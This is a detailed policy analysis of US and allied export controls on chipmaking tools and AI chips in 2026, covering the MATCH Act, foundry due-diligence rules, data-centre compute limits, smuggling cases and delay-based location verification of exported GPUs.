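The Dutch government opposes the bill outright. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He objects to American jurisdiction over Dutch exports and says the bill also covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). The second objection has some force, because immersion machines also make many older chips. Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* adds that he finds it inconsistent for Washington to demand more of its allies while licensing some advanced AI chips for China. If the bill becomes law, his government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures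 with the EU. Xinhua and Global Times are Chinese state media with an interest in a quarrel between allies, but their accounts fit the Dutch reporting.

The Dutch government does not oppose export controls in principle. It prefers to judge licences case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Japan's 2023 rules are the clearest evidence of its position and reflect a similar preference. Japanese officials reportedly do not presume that a licence should be refused. The Japanese companies most exposed to the MATCH Act are Tokyo Electron, which services its machines in China, and Nikon, whose most advanced immersion system the bill covers.

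ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. For 2025, Zhang puts the share at 29.1% and IO+ puts it at 33%, possibly because one figure counts only new machines. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, estimated that a complete ban on servicing would reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Servicing and upgrades make up a little over a quarter of ASML's sales worldwide. If the proportion is similar in China, they bring in only about 5% of the company's total revenue there, so the estimate presumably also includes new machines that Chinese customers would not buy if nobody could maintain them.

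### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

China's commerce ministry warned in April 2026 that it would take "necessary measures" if the MATCH Act became law. The Netherlands has already faced measures of this kind in a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips that cars need in large numbers. Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have included Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take powers over Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that the company's technology and production would leave Europe.

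China responded within days by blocking exports of Nexperia's finished products. The company made many of its wafers in Europe but sent most of its chips to China for packaging, so the ban cut off much of its supply. Honda reduced production in North America, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. China began to allow exemptions after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

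The dispute was about control of a company, so it is only a rough guide to how China would respond to restrictions on tools. But it shows that China can retaliate in ways that hurt industries far removed from the product in dispute. Carmakers had no part in the decision but suffered much of the harm, and the crisis eased only after two other governments met. A Dutch minister considering whether to stop ASML's servicing therefore has to worry about car factories as well as ASML. The MATCH Act as drafted offers allies no compensation if China retaliates. Under the House texts, officials would only have to assess what further incentives allies might need.

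### How toolmakers affect chip security

Chipmaking tools help determine how many chips China can make outside any allied agreement, even though toolmakers install nothing in the chips themselves. If every American-designed chip reported its location, a buyer who disliked this could turn to Huawei, provided Huawei had chips to spare, much as India fell back on its own Param supercomputer.

So far Huawei seems to have had few AI chips to spare. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them within China. That estimate is eighteen months old and came from an official defending his own controls, so it is weak evidence of output at the end of 2026. Evidence about chipmaking machines gives a better idea of what limits production. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on ASML's immersion systems, and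 China has no equivalent ready for volume production. Tom's Hardware reports that nobody has confirmed that the leading Chinese candidate, from SMEE, is in production use.

China is much less dependent in other categories. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and too few to replace Tokyo Electron's machines quickly. Chinese companies have also built up stocks. According to IO+, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC hold enough ASML immersion machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would not take away the many tools that Chinese factories already have, so it is hard to accept the claim by Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved the bill, that without these tools "China can't make their own chips" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

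A ban on servicing might have a faster effect. IO+ expects yields, the share of chips that work, to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the plants would stop. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire their service engineers in China, and Chinese chipmakers could hire them away. Parts are a bigger problem, because an immersion system regularly needs a new laser, which usually comes from Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, or from Japan's Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether the bill would stop both companies from supplying lasers. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply a replacement, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry.

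On this evidence, lithography controls have probably kept the supply of rival chips small, and may do so for several more years. The case for controlling other equipment is weaker, because Chinese substitutes are further along and stricter controls would give Chinese factories more reason to buy them. Dassen makes the same argument about ASML's machines, although he has a commercial interest in it. New security features would take several years to reach production, so the allies would need to start on them while China still depends on imported lithography.

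### A smaller CoCom for tools

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies to align their controls with those of the United States. The main alternative is a standing agreement among the few countries that supply the tools, sometimes called "CoCom 2.0". CSIS saw the 2023 deal as a step towards such an agreement. It wanted Germany and South Korea, which supply components and some tools, to join next, and ideally the whole EU. A small group could act much faster than Wassenaar, where adding an item can take up to three years. It could also openly aim its controls at China, which Wassenaar's founding document rules out. Like-minded Wassenaar members already coordinate some controls informally without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one".

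A common list of machines would be the easiest step, since every prospective member can already write one into national law. To close the present gaps, members would also need common rules on servicing, parts and named buyers, some of which would require new legislation in Europe. They would also have to decide how much say each has over the others' sales. If the new group revived CoCom's veto and applied it to chips as well as tools, the Netherlands could block Nvidia's sales to China, which Washington would be unlikely to accept. Without a veto, an ally could still have to give up sales of tools while the United States licensed sales of chips. Membership would be more attractive if Washington offset the uneven costs of its controls, as Park suggests, particularly if this included help against Chinese retaliation.

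Critics of the American approach object that pressure gives allied companies a reason to design out US parts and so escape US jurisdiction. That would be very difficult under the MATCH Act's definitions, because a toolmaker would have to replace its American components and also every chip made with American equipment, which now means nearly all chips. But American leverage also comes from the threat to cut ASML off from technology it needs, including the light sources that Cymer makes in San Diego. ASML could not replace these soon, but it could place new development work elsewhere, and each part it moved would weaken the threat a little. The MATCH Act might therefore align tool controls while making the Netherlands and Japan more reluctant to accept American parts, or American-run checks, in a later agreement on chip security.

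## US rules that make foundries check whose chip they are making

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, before packaging) made by TSMC. US rules had barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. Press reports traced the die to an order from Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and alerted the Commerce Department. CSIS, citing government officials, later put the number of such dies at more than two million. Huawei's 910C uses two of them, so they could have supplied up to a million processors, five times what the head of BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

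Controls on chipmaking tools limit what Chinese factories can make, but they don't stop a Chinese designer from ordering chips from a factory in Taiwan. The US government has tried to prevent this by making foundries and packaging firms check their customers. It issued one rule in January 2025 and a stricter one that took effect on 19 November 2026. Both are interim final rules, which bind companies at once while BIS collects comments.

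### What a foundry can see in a design

A designer sends the foundry a layout, a set of files that describe the pattern of every layer. The foundry therefore knows the size of the die, the manufacturing process and roughly how many transistors the die holds. The export controls depend on performance, which is harder to work out from a layout. They use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

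TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations.

The main category of controlled AI chips, 3A090.a, has two thresholds, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). A chip belongs to the category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of 1,600 qualifies if its die is 270 square millimetres or smaller. Without the density test, a buyer could avoid the main threshold by using a larger number of small, efficient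 chips.

A chip's performance depends partly on its clock speed and on how many of its circuits the designer switches on in the finished product, and a foundry may know neither. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the January 2025 rule published in the Federal Register, acknowledges that performance can be difficult to assess from a design file and that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the file at all.

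A foundry can also make dies for a controlled product without knowing it, because the dies may be combined later in packaging. Suppose a customer orders dies of 500 square millimetres with a TPP of 2,600 each. Their performance density is 5.2, so each die passes both tests. If a packaging firm elsewhere then joins two of them, the product has a TPP of 5,200 and falls under the controls.

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it. But some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance thresholds, and a customer could order a die with just under 50 billion. BIS therefore based the 2025 rule on facts that companies can check without relying on the customer. A foundry already knows which generation of its process, or node, it is using, and it can work with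 the packaging firm to establish the packaged product's transistor count.

### Approved and authorised designers

Under the rule, a foundry or packaging firm must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the firm has one of several specified grounds for thinking otherwise. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) quotes the current text, which applies this presumption to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below that also meet certain transistor-count criteria. A customer's own statement about the chip's performance is enough to overcome the presumption only if the customer belongs to one of two groups.

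To become approved, chip designers apply to BIS and convince an interagency committee that they are unlikely to divert chips. BIS lists approved designers in its regulations and keeps a parallel list for packaging firms. It has no such list for foundries, according to JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, so TSMC and Samsung cannot earn a general exemption from checking whose chips they are making.

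Authorised designers have a provisional status and need not have gone through that review. JD Supra lists three conditions:

1. The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in the US Country Groups A:1 or A:5.
2. It is not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and has no ultimate parent company with headquarters there.
3. It agrees to give the foundry certain information, which the foundry reports to BIS.

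The reports are quarterly, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. BIS (2026) postponed the stricter conditions for keeping provisional authorised status from 13 April to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer will also need to have applied for approval, and its authorised status will lapse 180 days after it applies. If BIS takes longer than that to decide, an honest designer could be neither authorised nor approved.

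US country group A:1 consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and A:5 of close partners with the easiest licensing terms. Taiwan is in neither group, so the rule names it separately; otherwise its large chip-design industry could not have qualified. Israel is also in neither group, but the rule does not name it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) therefore predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips that have not already gained approval. An American company's design centre in Israel is probably unaffected, because the test is where the company has its headquarters.

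### What changed for foundries in November 2026

Before November, a designer that was neither approved nor authorised could still rely on the foundry, or an approved packaging firm, to attest to the finished chip's characteristics and so show that it was not a controlled one. The new rule removes both options for many designers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It applies to designers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent from, countries that Washington lists for national-security, missile or arms-embargo reasons, and to those from five countries that BIS considers likely places for diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These designers now generally need to be approved or authorised.

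A start-up in Singapore or Malaysia would probably need approval, because neither country seems to be in the groups whose companies can be authorised. A small company that designs phone processors may therefore have to go through a review meant for makers of AI chips.

The rule also requires a foundry or packaging firm to get a licence to transfer a controlled advanced chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Under the older approach, a chip for a customer in a friendly country could often go ahead because its destination was harmless.

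It is less clear how well this would have stopped the Huawei order. Sophgo was a Chinese company, so it could not have qualified as authorised, and BIS would presumably not have approved it. But a buyer like Huawei can use a front company in Taiwan or Europe, and the foundry would then have to find out who owned or controlled the designer. The requirement to have applied for approval should help, since BIS can consult intelligence that TSMC does not have.

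### The data-centre test

The same rule deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power instead of buying chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres grew in Malaysia and its neighbours while Chinese companies appeared free to rent the most advanced AI chips there, though they could not lawfully buy them. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of TPP. Suppliers add up the TPP of all the chips involved, including those at separate sites that share computing work.

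Nvidia's H100 performs 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832,

and the number of chips needed to reach the threshold is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96.

A data centre could thus provide Chinese customers with 757 H100s, but a 758th would cross the threshold. National Law Review calculates that 334 of the newer B200s would also cross it, as would five racks of 72. At about 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw roughly half a megawatt before cooling, which is a small installation by current standards. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, had allowed each customer 26.9 million units a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. That allowance covered shipments, whereas the new threshold measures Chinese companies' access.

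Published summaries differ on what counts towards the 12 million. Holland & Knight refers to computing power provided to "companies" from the embargoed countries, which suggests that all such customers count together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the amount provided to a single company. The difference could be large for a data centre with dozens of small Chinese customers.

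Suppliers must obtain evidence about the data centre's customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The duties continue after delivery. A data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs permission, even for chips it installed before then. Data centres that were already doing so when the rule appeared have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

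The supercomputer safeguards also restricted how a machine could be used after its sale, but they put guards and auditors on site, whereas a data centre mostly supplies documents. Checking the chips' location would help little, because they would be where their owner said they were. The rule also exempts computing used exclusively for systems that recommend products or content to consumers, provided the parties file a report. An outside inspector would find it hard to confirm that nobody was training a large model on the same chips.

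The new control applies to foreign data centres, so a Chinese company could also avoid it by renting chips in the United States. Or the company might split its work among several unconnected suppliers, though training one large model that way would be difficult.

BIS also reinterpreted a 2023 control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now says this phrase always covered data centres where more than half of the computing power went to such a company, and it advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. National Law Review is openly sceptical of this claim, as many suppliers had thought such rentals were lawful. The reinterpretation may make allied companies wary of any security system in which Washington alone interprets the rules.

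### What factories could add to a chip's security

Foundry checks and chip security mechanisms protect against different people. Keys and location checks help when an honest designer sells a chip and someone later diverts it, but a dishonest designer can leave them out. Huawei, for example, would not have ordered a die that reported its location to the US government. The foundry has to refuse a dishonest designer's order before it makes the chips.

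The table separates what the law now requires, what companies do for their own reasons, and what has only been proposed. The entries on commercial practice describe the industry in general, since companies differ.

| Measure | Who would carry it out | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse designs from unlisted companies | TSMC, Samsung, packaging firms | US law for controlled advanced chips, unless BIS grants a licence |
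| Report on designers | TSMC, Samsung | US law for authorised designers, every quarter |
| Confirm where memory went | Packaging firms, to SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron | US law when companies use a particular licence exception |
| Record each die | Foundries and packaging firms | Factories track wafers and test results for quality; no shared government register |
| Put a unique key in each die | Foundries or test contractors | Some designers order it for their own chips; export rules do not require it |
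| Count output for outside inspectors | Foundries, memory makers and packaging firms | Proposed; companies keep counts for their own business |

A foundry could record each die's wafer, position on the wafer and test result. The tester could write an identifier into tiny fuses on the die, which cannot easily be reset. If investigators later found the die inside a Huawei processor, they could trace it to a customer and a batch in hours. This would have shortened the search in 2024, although it would not have prevented the order. Placing a secret key in the die requires more care, because someone at the factory could copy it.

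Counting output checks the factory as well as the customer. A standard wafer has room for about sixty of the largest dies, so 1,000 wafers would produce about 60,000. If 70% passed their tests, inspectors would expect 42,000 good dies and would also want to know what happened to the other 18,000. A die that runs slower than intended may still be useful to a buyer with few alternatives, so the factory would have to record that it destroyed the rejects or sell them under the same rules as the good dies.

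Counting memory stacks is a separate way to check the same numbers. One B200 uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 80,000 stacks should correspond to about 10,000 processors, less some losses in packaging. A packaging firm that secretly assembled more would need extra memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could notice unusual orders. A large hidden stock of memory would defeat the comparison, so this check would work better as a warning than as proof.

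Part of this paper trail exists. The United States placed controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, partly because, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes, earlier controls had focused on processors. An exception lets memory makers supply a packaging site without an individual licence under certain conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, the designer must buy the memory directly, the memory must travel directly to the packaging site, and that site must confirm in writing that it packaged the chips and sent them to the designer. SK Hynix can therefore learn what happened to a shipment. Using these confirmations to check output would require comparing them with the foundry's figures and the designer's sales, which no company can do from its own records.

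### Taiwan, South Korea and the companies' objections

Taiwan has taken some steps of its own. It has listed Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply them. Its National Security Act also punishes people who pass designated core technologies, including chip processes at 14 nanometres and below, to foreign powers. South Korea requires companies to report or seek approval for transfers abroad of its national core technologies, which include advanced memory.

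These laws protect the countries' manufacturing knowledge and, in Taiwan's case, block open sales to named companies. Unlike the United States, neither country seems to require its foundries to investigate the designer behind every advanced order. TSMC and Samsung make those checks chiefly because the foreign direct product rule puts their chips under US jurisdiction. If Taipei and Seoul adopted matching rules, their own officials could inspect the factories and punish false declarations, which BIS cannot easily do from Washington.

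Foundries have reason to be wary of rules that expose their customers. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia and its rival AMD, and both need to trust it to keep their plans separate. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* notes that the 2025 rule gives more visibility into a factory's customers. The node and transistor count covered by the rule reveal little about how a chip works. Output counts would be more sensitive because they would show how many chips a designer was about to sell, which several designers do not publish. Companies might be more willing to give that number to their own government than to a foreign one, particularly if an allied register stored totals and left the design files at the foundry.

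Compliance also takes time. In late November Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had held several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it reviewed them under the new rule, according to The Vanguard USA, which relied on a summary by Tom's Hardware. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the reports do not say how many shipments were held or for how long. An industry source told Nikkei that the rule affects phone processors and driver-assistance chips as well as data-centre products, and that it would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. The complaint is plausible, since factories have used 16- and 14-nanometre processes for about ten years and many ordinary products contain chips made with them. After the Huawei case, TSMC also has more to lose from one wrong shipment than from delaying a small customer's order by a month.

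American chip companies also worry about markets. In its comment on the 2025 rule, *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that other governments were negotiating preferential access for their companies while the United States had negotiated none. A designer that faces months of review to get on an American list may look for a foundry outside the system. It would find few at the most advanced nodes, but Chinese foundries offer 14-nanometre production, which is about where the new presumption begins. The rule is therefore most likely to drive away customers for the least advanced chips it covers, which matter least to AI.

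## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location checks

Foundry checks may catch a dishonest designer, but a smuggler can still buy genuine Nvidia chips through a company legally allowed to own them, then ship them to China. Stopping this requires knowing where the chips are after delivery. In late November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to run software that can verify their chips' location. The Chip Security Act, one of the bills in the US defence package, would require some kind of location check on AI chips sent abroad, though not necessarily an electronic one.

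Estimates of the smuggling are rough. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, estimates in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* that 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion were smuggled in 2024. That is $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, a plausible price for an advanced processor. The group has a reason to prefer high figures, but the gap of more than $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian trade records suggests smuggling on a broadly similar scale. Chinese buyers have good reason to pay smugglers' prices. FDD Action (2026), another group that backs the bill, quotes a former US official who said the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best.

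Even the number of chips in a single case can be hard to determine. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, describes charges against three people accused of plotting to send 600 Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. That would be about $283,000 per chip, which is closer to the price of an eight-chip server. If the 600 items were servers, the case involved 4,800 chips.

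### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One of the men co-founded the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a congressional statement valuing the chips in the billions of dollars.

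The charges include a staged inspection, summarised in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The real servers had allegedly already gone to China. The defendants replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. The Washington Examiner, apparently describing the same case, reports that the defendants used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

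If the allegations are true, the inspectors relied on evidence that is cheap to copy. A sticker with the right serial number costs almost nothing, and an empty metal case looks much like a full one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check their guides' identities against names submitted in advance, look for disturbed labels and confirm that the equipment runs. A stronger test is attestation, a signed reply from a powered-on chip, which a replica cannot produce on its own. But a replica could be cabled to a real chip elsewhere that supplies the signature. The reply would then take longer to arrive, and location checks rely on this delay.

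Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. BIS has export filings, but these record what a customer has received, not what it still has. The general record-keeping rules do not cover inventories. BIS required inventory logs and half-yearly reports from one class of data centre, which it called validated end users, but according to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule that tightened the checks on chip designers also abolished that class.

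### How a delay limits a chip's distance

Delay-based location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the chip's recorded public key.
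4. The server works out the greatest distance the signals could have covered in that time.

The calculation in the last step is

d ≤ v × (t − p) / 2,

where d is the distance, v is the speed of the signal, t is the round-trip time and p is the shortest time in which the chip could have produced its signature. Dividing by two allows for the journey in both directions. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds and the server makes no allowance for signing, the chip is at most

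200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres

away by fibre. If signing certainly takes at least 2 milliseconds, the limit falls to 800 kilometres. The server has to be careful with this correction, because a chip that signs faster than expected could be farther away than the calculation allows.

A limit of 1,000 kilometres is useful, though loose, because export controls mostly need to rule out prohibited locations. Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a signal through fibre needs nearly 20 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan, whatever route the signal took. This holds even if a smuggler uses radio links, which carry signals at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, because the limit would then be 1,500 kilometres.

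Real networks are slower than these figures suggest, because data take detours and wait in queues. A chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore and could in principle reply in 3 milliseconds. If congestion raises this to 12 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 1,200 kilometres. At 25 milliseconds the limit is 2,500 kilometres, which includes part of southern China, so an honest owner fails the check. Congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so the server sends many challenges at different times and uses the fastest reply.

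Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, so it could be in either Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta. If a second server in Kuala Lumpur receives a reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres of that city, so it cannot be in Jakarta, though it could still be in Sumatra. Servers have to be close to the chips when the chips are near a country they are not allowed in. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from China, so a server there can rule out China only if the reply arrives within 1.4 milliseconds.

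Avellar and Grunewald list several ways to cheat. An owner can send traffic by a roundabout route to lengthen the delay, or use a private fibre line to shorten it. Both tricks work best against a system that estimates a chip's position from typical internet delays. They are much less useful against one that calculates a maximum distance from the speed of light, because a longer delay only makes the chip fail the check and a private line cannot carry a signal faster than light. An attacker who controls a landmark server can cheat more easily, by reporting any delay he likes. A copied private key also defeats the check.

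The method is fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. This is good evidence that existing chips can answer the challenges, but it does not show how well the system would withstand a well-funded owner with several months to try to defeat it.

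### What a location check misses

A chip can reply to a location check only when it has power and a network connection. It has neither during shipping and storage, so a smuggler who diverts it before installation does not have to defeat the check. The first sign of trouble would be the chip's failure to report. If the rules allow a buyer several months to install the equipment, the chip could be running in China long before anyone asks about it.

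It is also hard to tell why a chip that used to report its location has stopped. The owner may have switched it off, moved it to a network with no outside connection or sent it for repair. In a study cited by Avellar and Grunewald, a supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of hardware faults. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year. Someone would have to account for these faulty chips, or owners could easily claim that missing chips had broken.

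A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia, the chips stay where the licence says they should be. BIS's new data-centre rule uses customer records to deal with remote access, and a location check adds little to it.

### Ten ways to check on exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods that they think BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. Six check where the chips are, two check who is buying them and two check what the buyers use them for. The ratings are their own judgements.

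| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Location | Low | Low |
| On-site inspection | Location | High | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Location | Medium | Moderate, mostly during installation |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Location | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to return a chip | Location | High | Moderate |
| Delay-based verification | Location | High | Low |
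| Closer checks on customers | Buyer | Medium | Low |
| Audits of those customer checks | Buyer | Medium | Low |
| Comparing declared use with the buyer's business | Use | Low | Low |
| Audits of computing power supplied by cloud firms | Use | Medium | Moderate |

The return requests are the most unusual idea. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If a fraction f of the chips is missing and BIS asks for n of them, the probability that it asks for at least one missing chip is about

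1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips were missing, 60 requests would give a 95% chance of discovering it. If a shell company had sent its whole stock to China, one request would be enough. The method works on chips that are switched off or still in their boxes, which a delay check cannot detect. But it would be diplomatically awkward, because companies in Singapore or Malaysia would be handing equipment to American officials in their own countries. An allied agreement could let local officials receive the chips instead.

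The high rating for delay-based verification seems generous for a method with only a rudimentary prototype, at least if it has to work alone. But Avellar and Grunewald would use it for continuous monitoring, and would send an inspector or arrange a video tour when a chip fails to respond. An owner could use AI to generate convincing video of a full data centre, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that auditors ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack.

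BIS would struggle to do all of this itself. The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would give it enough resources. They would rely heavily on accredited private auditors, though BIS has no system for accrediting them. Avellar and Grunewald also point out that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because they concentrated on inspecting known facilities. BIS could likewise find no violations at registered data centres and still know little about chips that never reached one.

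### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a free service for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs. A small program on each server sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. According to Nvidia's product description, the data covers power use, temperature, workload levels, memory and network performance, and hardware errors. The program also records which drivers and firmware the server runs, so operators can spot misconfigured machines. Customers can read the source code, and Nvidia describes the program as "read-only", meaning it cannot change a server's settings, which may reassure customers who fear remote shutdown.

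The service can also check a GPU's attestation, a signed report of its configuration, against a reference record that Nvidia made when it built the firmware. The check runs daily or on request and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia offers it on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Most of the chips smuggled in 2024 were presumably Hopper or older, because Blackwell had barely begun to ship.

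On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the service. Neoclouds are cloud companies, smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the estimated number smuggled to China in 2024 alone. Nvidia also said that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Both are Nvidia's own policies, so it can change them without asking any government.

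The announcement gave Fleet Intelligence a second purpose. Nvidia now calls it a tool for verifying the location and identity of products for export compliance, and Eastland reports that it can track processors for US government audits. But the product description does not explain how the service determines a location. Customers can group their servers by site, but this may simply rely on them telling Nvidia where the servers are. According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a method based on how long signals take to travel between a chip and servers Nvidia runs, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

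Nvidia does not seem to have published the accuracy of this method, the number and locations of its landmark servers, or the results of any independent attempt to fool it. It has also not said what happens when a customer removes the program or a chip stops reporting, or how much information it will give to BIS. These details matter especially because the customer controls the computer that runs the program. A cloud company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to keep the program running, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one order does not, and it might never install the chips.

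Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the new US rules were another hurdle for honest customers who had already passed their checks, but he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it would help his customers get approval. An honest data centre would probably find it less trouble to prove its location than to wait for a delayed licence.

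### The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025. The bill had seven co-sponsors from both parties and would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered AI chip before export. By July, a revised draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) had extended this deadline to a year. The draft contains the old and new wording side by side, so readers can see what the sponsors were giving up. Huizenga prepared another version in August as an amendment to that year's defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025)), but the measure did not become law.

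The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, and approved it by 42 votes to 0 (official action recorded in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*). Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and industry feedback (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). In June he offered a longer version as an amendment to the next defence bill. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*).

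The Senate was slower to act on the defence bill but more definite about chips. In mid-July its leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act to their version, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns sales of advanced chips to China (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026)). By November the Senate version contained all three, though the administration had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's sources said the bills changed little before going into the final package, whose text is still unpublished.

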